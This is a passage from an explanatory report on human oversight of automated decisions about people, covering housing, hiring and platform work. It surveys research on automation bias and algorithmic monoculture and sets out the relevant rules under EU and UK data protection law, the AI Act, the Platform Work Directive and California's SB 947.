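His objection depends on how accurate the reviewer is. If she were right 95% of the time, the errors would fall from 50 to 35. Leaving a family homeless by mistake could also do more harm than housing one that narrowly failed to qualify. And an audit that corrects the database next year wouldn't help Taylor get a home this year. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions in addition to rules for whole systems, and an agency could offer both.

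The third premise has become harder to defend since Huq wrote. A language model can now read an applicant's explanation in her own words and revise its recommendation. Someone who wants a human listener has to argue that being heard means more than having one's reasons processed, perhaps because only a person can grasp what it is like to lose a home. Huq regards wanting human contact for its own sake as little more than a matter of taste that later generations may not share. That seems too dismissive of people who are about to lose something important, but it is fair to ask why a person should make the decision rather than just talk with them.

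Respect might also require judging people by what they did rather than by statistics about similar people. Huq illustrates the difference with an example adapted from a philosopher, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, can guess from those odds that the screen is blue, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen was actually red, the owner was unlucky, but something went wrong with the friend's eyesight.

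A guess like the owner's can be good enough for predicting who will miss a rent payment, but it is a poor basis for punishing someone. If a shop dismissed every cashier whose till records resembled those of past thieves, an honest cashier could lose her job whatever she did. But Huq notes that software can use evidence about an individual, such as a video of the till, and that people often rely on statistics too. So the shop needs better evidence before it dismisses anyone, whether a manager or software makes the decision.

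### What the data leave out

The argument from judgement is that a machine decides from the information it receives, but some cases depend on a fact that nobody thought to record, and a person may notice that fact. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula may predict quite reliably that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction.

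Meehl nevertheless predicted in 1954 that combining the facts by a fixed rule would outperform expert judgement. Much of the research that Huq reviews supports him. In one study of domestic violence cases, 20% of the defendants whom judges released offended again, and the researchers estimated that following a machine's forecasts could have halved that rate. Two studies found that probation officers' overrides made an assessment tool less accurate. Green bases part of his case against oversight rules on similar evidence.

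Human judges are also inconsistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, a simple kind of algorithm, were no longer binding. One later study found that the differences between judges had doubled, so that a defendant could get six months more by being assigned to a harsh judge. Judges may reasonably disagree about what a crime deserves, so inconsistency isn't the same as error. But two similar defendants have a legitimate complaint if their sentences depend on which judge they get.

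People too often think they have found a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the software didn't consider. Suppose software gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. An officer knows a decisive fact in ten of the cases it gets wrong, and overrides those. She also overrides 50 others on a hunch, and the software was right in 45 of them. She corrects 15 decisions and spoils 45, so the number of correct decisions falls to 870. If she had overridden only the ten, it would have risen to 910. Overriding yes-or-no decisions improves accuracy only if the software is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

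Most of this evidence concerns predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that decisions about people also involve emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees. He considers machines unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, including many that courts make, and for decisions where good data don't exist. A housing office could let software predict which tenants will fall behind with the rent, but however accurate the prediction, deciding whether to evict a family in December would still require a moral judgment.

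### A better system that fails the same people

A machine's consistency can cause harm. Suppose 1,000 reliable tenants each apply to the same ten landlords, who have plenty of flats. If the landlords decide for themselves, each wrongly refuses 20% of the tenants, but they make different mistakes, so a tenant refused by one will probably be accepted by another. A screening system wrongly refuses only 10%, but if all ten landlords use it, it refuses the same 100 tenants every time.

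| Who decides | Wrongful refusals | Tenants refused by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten human landlords | 2,000 | Almost certainly none |
| One shared system | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ten unrelated systems | 1,000 | Almost certainly none |

The shared system makes half as many errors as the human landlords, but it leaves 100 people with nowhere to live. The other 900 get ten offers each, though they need only one. The system would still do better than every landlord in tests that compare it with one landlord at a time.

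*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization. In its experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably showed more homogenization, so ten products from ten suppliers may be less independent than they look. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the alternative for any one user. When every employer uses the same ranking, for example, an applicant it underrates never gets a fresh assessment. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes such systems as bottlenecks that can shut people out of many opportunities at once, and notes that few organisations can afford to build their own.

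The 100 tenants in the example have a strong complaint, but they don't necessarily need a human decision. Ten unrelated systems would also solve their problem, as the last row of the table shows. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that even a single "ensemble" of many algorithms can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. But an ensemble that averaged its members' scores would still give every landlord the same answer about a tenant, whereas one that picked a member at random for each application would spread the errors across more tenants.

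People make correlated errors too. If ten landlords all distrust foreign names, they will reject the same tenants even without software. If they all simply accept the same software score, their decisions are no more independent than if the software had made them. A person helps most when she uses evidence that the shared system lacks, for instance by phoning an applicant's previous landlord.

### Taking decisions back

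The argument from control is about what happens over many years. Suppose the housing office first lets software sort applications, then allocate flats, then handle rent arrears and finally answer complaints. The argument runs:

1. Each step is small and sensible on its own.
2. Each step also removes some of the staff, skills and records that the office would need to decide without the software.
3. Nobody ever considers all the steps together.
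4. The office can therefore lose the ability to take its decisions back without anyone having chosen this, and it should keep some decisions in human hands to prevent it.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) uses the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. People opt for a future when they confront a large, often irreversible choice as their own, and drift into one through inertia or procedure. The paper is mainly about choices such as a career, but it also covers groups and organisations. By this distinction, the housing office is drifting, even though it holds a meeting before every step.

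Crootof (2019) warns in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* that law could get stuck in a similar way if courts rely on AI. Huq explains one way this might happen. A machine needs a fully specified goal, while a human judge can apply a vague standard such as "reasonable" and gradually adapt its meaning as society changes.

Huq answers that a political system can build in ways to correct itself without having a person make each decision. A legislature could review the software every two years, or make its authorisation expire. Flint, Michigan, has already taken decisions back from software. In 2018 the city gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a highly effective program that located defective water pipes. People chose where to look instead, and found far fewer defective pipes.

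Flint had delegated only one task, and only recently. An office that has delegated dozens of tasks over twenty years may have a legal right to switch off its software but nobody who can do the work. Appeals are only a partial remedy. Crootof describes a plan, reported from Estonia, for an algorithm to decide contract disputes worth up to €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that it was developing an AI judge. If few people appealed under such a scheme, judges would get little practice and would see only the disputes that someone thought worth pursuing.

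The delay caused by human approval is a drawback, but it can also be a reason to require approval, because it can limit how often a system is used. Huq gives the example of armed drones, which a government might use more often if no person had to take part in each strike. He accepts that there could be a duty to keep a human in the loop if this reduced drone use without seriously harming the war effort.

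Most offices can return decisions to people later only if they pay to keep officers in practice while the software still works well and the expense looks wasteful. If the housing office handles 20,000 applications a year, it could pick 5% at random for officers to decide without the software. At two hours each, these 1,000 cases would take 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job, and would give each of five officers 200 cases a year to practise on. The office could also keep comparing officers' decisions with the software's, which is possible only while officers still decide some cases.

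## What the law counts as a human decision

The housing clerk who reads out a score cannot affect the result, so data protection law in the EU and the UK would treat her office's refusals as automated decisions. If an officer considered each application and could change the outcome, the same refusals would be human decisions, and the special rules on automated decisions would not apply. Lawmakers and regulators have therefore had to work out how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

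### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated means.

Article 22 covers only decisions that have a legal effect on someone, such as cancelling a contract or refusing a benefit, or that affect them about as seriously. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

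An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the regulation does not define the word. In guidelines of 2017, European data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. On their view, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee glance at each case, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The authorities also treat Article 22 as a ban, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected.

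The Dutch authority published more detailed guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. For example, a housing officer who only rechecks the software's calculations hasn't done enough if the applicant has an illness that is missing from the data. The authority had little case law to guide it. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), quotes a complaint about "scarce precedents" in the courts.

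In August 2026 the same authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking Article 22. CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' complaints, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

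The events took place from 2018 to 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports Uber's reply that its policies include human reviews. The regulator's finding and Uber's reply could both be true if people looked at the cases only after the software had blocked the drivers, or if Uber introduced the reviews later. The case would have been harder to classify if a person had reviewed the decisions in a hurry.

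### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After her bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

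The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges also saw a gap in people's protection, because a bank often doesn't know how the agency calculated a score, and the agency would owe no explanation if it had made no decision. Since the judgment, a supplier of scores can't assume that its customer's staff will count as the human decision-makers.

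The Court set no figure for "draws strongly". Suppose a bank's staff refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. They may be rubber-stamping the scores, or they may have read every file and found that the scores were usually right. To find out, the bank could give other staff the same files with the scores hidden. If the second group refused only 700, the scores probably decided many of the 280 extra refusals.

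People affected by an automated decision can ask for the logic behind it. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court required organisations to explain the procedure and principles they had actually applied. Rijo adds that an organisation claiming a trade secret must put that claim to the authority or a court rather than simply refuse. Because this right covers only automated decisions, an organisation that wrongly describes its decisions as human can avoid explaining them until someone challenges the description.

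### The UK's more permissive rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament wrote into law a test that EU authorities had set out only in guidelines.

The Act also changed what organisations may automate. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A letting agency in the EU that wants software to reject rental applicants must show that automation is necessary for a contract or authorised by law, or get the applicants' explicit consent. A British agency can usually automate the decision if it tells applicants about it,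 lets them respond to it and contest it, and provides a human review on request. It needs stronger grounds to use sensitive data.

Ministers can also adjust the definition. In the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), Parliament lets them specify when there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement. Article 22D gives them a similar power under the rules for other organisations. In principle, a minister could decide that a quick approval counts as meaningful human involvement for some kinds of decision.

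### What the regulator would ask

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the regulator lists what the human should do and have:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
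- have the ability to influence the outcome, and the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The person has to meet these criteria in every case, and the organisation should record how they took part. They must also act before the organisation applies the decision. Designing the system doesn't count, because it happens long before anyone's case arises, and neither does typing in the data. The ICO illustrates the tests with several examples:

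| Situation | How the ICO classifies it |
|---|---|
| A personnel manager reviews clocking-in data, then warns an employee about lateness | Meaningful human involvement |
| Software predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift | Solely automated |
| Software decides whether to offer a higher credit limit, and a person looks only if the customer challenges the result | Solely automated |
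| A shop chooses which payment cards to take, and a machine rejects the others | A human decision, because a person set the rule |

The benefits officer with 90 seconds for each case would fail these tests, because she has no time to read the claimant's file. But the draft sets no minimum time and doesn't require employers to measure how many errors reviewers catch. An employer could adopt a procedure that meets every test on paper without knowing whether it works.

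The ICO's reasoning in the payment card example has an awkward consequence. Suppose a landlord's website rejects anyone who earns less than three times the rent. Because a person set that rule, the landlord has probably made the decision. If the landlord replaced the rule with software that weighed income, savings and payment history, the decision would count as the software's. No human would consider the applicant's case under either system, but the safeguards would apply only if the landlord used the software, even though it might treat a retired applicant with large savings more fairly.

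The guidance still appears to be a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO expected to finish the guidance that summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect until 2027. Until then, organisations have the text of the Act and a good indication of how the ICO interprets it.

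### Pressing the button

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, thinks the UK's definition is too narrow. In its response to the consultation, EPIC (2026) warned of a "massive loophole" if the rules don't cover cases where a person acts only on the software's conclusion. A company could then have an employee press a button while the software made every decision that mattered.

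The ICO's draft had largely answered this two months before EPIC wrote. The ICO requires human involvement to be active and "not just a token gesture". If an employee only presses the button, the decision is still solely automated and the company must provide the safeguards.

EPIC's objection is more convincing as a prediction of what companies will do. The company is the first to decide whether its reviewers are doing enough. If it wrongly concludes they are, it won't tell people that software made the decision, so they will have less reason to suspect a mistake.

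The ICO's draft impact assessment *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) reports that only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data said they used automated decision-making in 2024. Many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead. The ICO infers that true automated decision-making is rare, because many systems keep some human involvement.

But human involvement in a decision may not be meaningful. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO examined recruitment and found that many employers were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. The impact assessment cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These self-reports don't establish whether anyone looked at each case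 before the decision took effect.

### Oversight under the AI Act

Under data protection law, a company can avoid the special rules on automated decisions by giving a person real influence over the outcome. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, however, apply even when a person makes the final decision. These systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly applies to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely.

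Article 14 is unusual for a law in that it mentions automation bias by name, and it requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Awareness probably isn't enough, since Vicente and Matute found that warnings reduced the harm from bad advice without removing it. A provider that printed a warning on every screen might satisfy this part of Article 14 and still leave most of the bias in place.

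The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has its own duties under Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give those people the "necessary support". Courts may have to decide whether support includes time. If it does, the benefits officer's employer would be breaking the law by leaving her too little time to read the files, but otherwise the employer could meet the duty even if she never opened a file, as long as she was well trained.

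Neither article generally requires a human in the loop. A human on the loop may be enough, depending on the risks. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, but the law can exempt police and border authorities where two checks would be disproportionate.

These duties were to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them six days before that date. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main general limit on automated decisions about people in the EU.

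The European Commission wants to change that article too, in a separate bill. The proposal appears in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating document dated 20 February. The change would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions under the three existing exceptions. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise".

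At present, a small lender may struggle to show that it needs software to decide on 20 applications a week, because an employee could read them. Under the proposal, the employee's availability would no longer count against the lender. The meaning of "solely" would stay the same, but companies would have less reason to add a token reviewer because more of them could automate decisions openly. The proposal had not become law by mid-October 2026, when Rijo still described the existing Article 22 as the rule in force.

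### Three hard cases

Suppose the housing office uses software to recommend which of 10,000 applicants to refuse. It could have an officer approve each recommendation with one click, check a sample, or look again only when someone appeals. No court has settled all of these cases, so some of the answers below are inferences from the laws and guidance:

| What the person does | EU GDPR | UK GDPR | EU AI Act, once its duties apply |
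|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each result with one click | Automated, so it needs a contract, a law or consent | Automated, but allowed with safeguards | Possibly enough, if the officer can override the system and has the skills and support to do so |
| Checks 5% of results before they go out | The other 95% are automated | The other 95% are automated | Possibly enough, depending on the risk |
| Reviews a result on appeal | The first decision is still automated | The first decision is still automated | Probably not enough alone |

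When an officer approves decisions with one click, whether the law counts them as human decisions depends largely on evidence of what she did. If the office's records show that she approved 200 refusals in ten minutes, she spent an average of three seconds on each and can't have considered them. A record of two minutes per case would be harder to interpret, because she might have spent the time reading the file or answering email. The office could strengthen its position by recording which documents she opened and why she agreed.

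Data protection law applies to each person's decision separately, so reviewing a sample does not make the remaining decisions human, although it is often a sensible way to find faults in a system. If officers properly review 500 of the 10,000 applications, those 500 decisions are human and the other 9,500 are automated. The ICO expressly rejects spot checks for this reason. Likewise, if an office keeps its officers in practice by giving them 5% of cases to decide without software, the decisions in the other 95% are still automated.

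The office also couldn't solve the problem by reviewing only the refusals. The ICO counts both approving and refusing access to a public service as significant decisions, so the automatic approvals would still need safeguards. This is less of a burden than it sounds because few people contest approvals, though an applicant might if the software offers them a flat that is too small.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) distinguishes human *involvement*, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human *intervention*, which the person affected can request afterwards. A thorough appeal can correct a wrong refusal, but it doesn't make the original refusal a human decision. Under the AI Act, the office would also need someone who can monitor the software and stop it, which an appeals officer who sees only disputed cases can't do.

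The reviewer on appeal must have the power to change the result and must consider any new evidence from the applicant. The ICO also advises organisations to track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may reveal a fault in the system.

A UK organisation has one month to act on a challenge and can take another two if the case is complex. EPIC objects that people may have to go without housing or food while they gather evidence and wait for an answer. A family that wins its appeal after three months may have lost the flat to someone else.

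## Hiring, discipline and dismissal

An employer that receives 1,000 applications for one job rarely has someone read them all. Many employers use software that scores each applicant for "fit", based on written answers or skills tests and on the weight the recruiter gives to qualities such as adaptability. A hiring manager sees the scores on a dashboard and chooses who goes on to the next stage.

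The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a 2026 study of employers that use these tools, found that many automate such decisions without realising it. Most of the employers described the scores as decision support because a manager made the selection. But they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. Managers were also unlikely to look at the answers of people with low scores.

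### One process, two kinds of decision

The ICO describes a tool that marks each applicant red, amber or green and lets the manager read their answers. She has been trained to review everyone, but in practice she concentrates on the green applicants, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them.

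Suppose 1,000 people apply, and the manager takes six minutes to read an application properly:

| Colour | Applicants | What the manager does | Her time | Whose decision it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 200 | Reads every application | 20 hours | The manager's |
| Amber | 150 | Reads the application | 15 hours | The manager's |
| Amber | 150 | Rejects it unopened | Almost none | The software's |
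| Red | 500 | Glances for five seconds, then rejects | 42 minutes | The software's |

All 1,000 people filled in the same form for the same manager, but only 350 of them got a human decision.

The manager also corrects only one kind of mistake. She will probably notice if the software gives a green mark to someone unsuitable, because she will read that person's application. But if it gives a red mark to 25 people she would have liked to interview, she will miss all of them, and the employer won't find out later because those people will be working somewhere else.

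The ICO says employers can either make sure that a person properly considers every applicant, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards, which include human review on request. Reading the other 650 applications would take the manager 65 hours, while reviewing applications on request would take her a little over three hours if one in 20 of those applicants asked. Many employers will presumably prefer the safeguards once they admit that their decisions are automated.

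Nobody knows how many employers reject applicants without human review. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. A 2024 American survey found that 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The true figures may be higher, because both surveys rely on employers' beliefs about their own procedures.

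### Following a biased recommendation

Reading every application helps only if the reader corrects the software's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an experiment led by the University of Washington, tested whether people would resist recommendations that favoured one race.

The researchers recruited 528 participants online and gave them four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally well qualified. Two were white men, and two were men from one other group, either Black, Hispanic or Asian. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural groups. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

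Participants chose first without AI and then with recommendations that the researchers had made up. Some recommendations were neutral, some were as biased as real language models had been in a simulation, and some always favoured the same group. The results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, were as follows:

| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
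|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Always for the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues also tested some participants' unconscious associations beforehand, as some workplace bias training does. This seemed to weaken the preference for candidates who fitted racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

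The participants were not professional recruiters. Because the four candidates were equally good, accepting the AI's recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie and did not lower the quality of the people chosen. A recruiter who could see that one applicant was better might have followed the AI less often. The researchers also discarded more than 400 rounds because of an error in how often the software recommended each candidate.

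The ties do show why it is hard to catch bias by reviewing one vacancy at a time. Choosing two white men and one Black man for a single job is unremarkable if all three are good. The bias appears only when someone counts the choices across many jobs. If a tool gives a green mark to 30% of white applicants and 15% of equally qualified Black applicants, the manager may find nothing wrong with any green application she opens. Someone has to compare the two rates. Baum and Laux would give this sort of work to a second overseer higher up.

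### Overruling a useful test

Managers can also make hiring worse by overruling a score. In "Discretion in Hiring" (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions to the test's ratings hired people who left sooner.

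If these managers had mostly been using information that the test didn't capture, their exceptions should have produced better recruits. The result suggests that many exceptions came from bias or misjudgement, much as Dell'Acqua's recruiters often overruled good advice. Some exceptions may still have been right, and how long people stay is only one measure of a good recruit.

### AI interviews, human decisions

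Software can also collect the evidence and leave the judgement to a person. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel tested this with a recruitment company whose AI agent interviews applicants by voice. According to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025), the experiment covered 70,884 applications for 48 entry-level customer service postings in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interview and a standardised test, then decided whom to hire.

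Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to get an offer. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the study, in which 18% more applicants started work and 17% more were still in the job after 30 days. These figures are so close that recruits from AI interviews must have been about as likely to last a month as other recruits, so the company doesn't seem to have filled more jobs by lowering its standards. The 2026 version adds that these recruits were no less productive.

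Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gain to more consistent interviews, which drew out more of the information recruiters need. Human interviewers vary more in how they interview, so their notes are harder to compare.

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports, however, that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes from AI interviews, and that technical faults disrupted roughly 7% of those interviews. The experiment had no group in which the AI made the decision, so it can't show whether the recruiters chose better than software would have. It does show that a person can keep the decision while much of the work before it is automated.

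These studies suggest that a rule of human review should require more than a person's approval. The manager with 500 red applicants could read a random 50 of them with the colours hidden, which would take five hours. If 5% of the red applicants were good and she recognised them, she would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. The employer could also compare the scores of different groups, and ask managers who overrule the software to name the fact it missed.

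### Drivers locked out of their accounts

Employers reject far more people than they dismiss, so they can spend more time on each dismissal. A company that dismisses ten people a year could spend three hours on each case, or 30 hours in total, which is less than a third of the time it would take to read 1,000 applications properly. Someone who loses a job also usually has more at stake than someone who doesn't get an interview.

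Companies dismiss many drivers and couriers by blocking their access to an app. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had blocked drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. It argued that its staff had taken part in the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges found that Uber had not shown this involvement was more than symbolic. They treated the decisions as solely automated, which entitled the drivers to an explanation of the logic behind them.

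In the Ola case, the court required Ola to explain more about how it used driver profiles, including a score for the probability of fraud. Both rulings help drivers, who can't see what happened in the company's office. If a company relies on human involvement, it needs evidence of what its staff did.

The GDPR's exceptions still let some companies automate dismissals. The EU has barred platforms, the companies that organise work through apps or websites, from doing this.

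### The Platform Work Directive

Article 10 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees, and the worker's consent doesn't create an exception.

Article 10 also requires a platform to employ enough people to oversee the software and to give them the training and authority to override its decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. Many review procedures lack this protection, so an overseer who reinstates too many drivers might worry about losing her job.

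At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how decisions made or supported by software affect workers, and involve their representatives in the evaluation. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that violated people's rights, it must take the steps needed to prevent such decisions in future, which can include changing the software or stopping its use. The evaluation could uncover a bias that nobody would notice in a single case.

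Article 11 gives workers a way to challenge decisions:

- They can get an explanation of any decision that software took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority and training for the job.
- If the platform blocks an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.
- They can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written reply.
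- If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

These rights apply even when a person made the decision with the software's help, so a platform can't avoid them by adding a reviewer, as a company sometimes can under the GDPR. Fines for infringing these articles can reach the GDPR's higher limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

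The directive doesn't define what a person must do to "take" a decision, so a platform could claim that an employee who approves each decision with a click has taken it. The Amsterdam court's reasoning would be a good argument against that claim, although the court was interpreting the GDPR.

Requiring a human decision can also cause delay when speed matters. If software detects at 2 a.m. that a stranger is using a driver's account, passengers are safer if the platform blocks it at once. Article 10's wording seems to require the platform to have someone on duty who can decide, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one.

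### Four countries by the deadline

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the requirements. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported in late November that eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft.

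The directive is hard to implement partly because it has to fit 27 systems of employment law. Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes a problem in Germany, where works councils usually represent employees. In January 2026 the Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app isn't an establishment that can have its own council. German legislators may therefore have to create another way for platforms to consult couriers about their software.

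Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting for the EU to weaken the rules. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, which can lead to fines. Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, worries that the Czech government might use the new law to reduce protections for other workers. She was speaking to EUobserver, whose report appears in Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).

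A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law implements it. A courier in Germany whose app locked him out on 3 December therefore still had to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing German law, while a courier in Italy could use the new rules.

### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law on automated dismissals, SB 947 (the "No Robo Bosses Act"), on 30 September 2026. It covers ordinary workplaces but not independent contractors. The law applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

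Suppose a warehouse uses software that scores its workers' productivity and recommends dismissing one of them. The law then works as follows:

1. The employer may not rely *solely* on the software to discipline or dismiss him.
2. If it relies *primarily* on the software's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the score or other information, such as personnel files, evaluations or witness interviews.
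3. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
4. When the employer tells the worker about a decision based primarily on software, it must give him a separate written notice. The notice has to state that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output. It also has to name a contact and explain that the employer may not retaliate against him for using his rights.
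5. The worker can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data that the software used.
6. In a legal case, once someone has shown that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on it or that it followed these rules.
7. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

The rules take effect on 1 July 2027. Employers and unions can waive them only in a collective agreement that does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. The law also exempts certain work that federal rules or contracts require, such as developing military products.

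The duty to corroborate has a weak point, because a reviewer may use the same data as the software. If a faulty scanner failed to record half of the worker's parcels, a reviewer who checked the score against the scanner's log would find that they agree. She would discover the fault only by looking at other evidence, such as the number of parcels that left the warehouse, or by asking the worker. The law allows these checks but doesn't require them.

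The penalty is also low. If three hours of corroboration cost an employer $180, it would save money by skipping the work unless it had at least a 36% chance of paying a single $500 penalty. Lawsuits raise the risk, since public prosecutors can seek punitive damages and legal fees. The law itself gives workers no right to sue. According to the National Law Review, some may try to do so through another California statute, which lets employees enforce labour law on behalf of themselves and their colleagues.

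### What the legislature dropped

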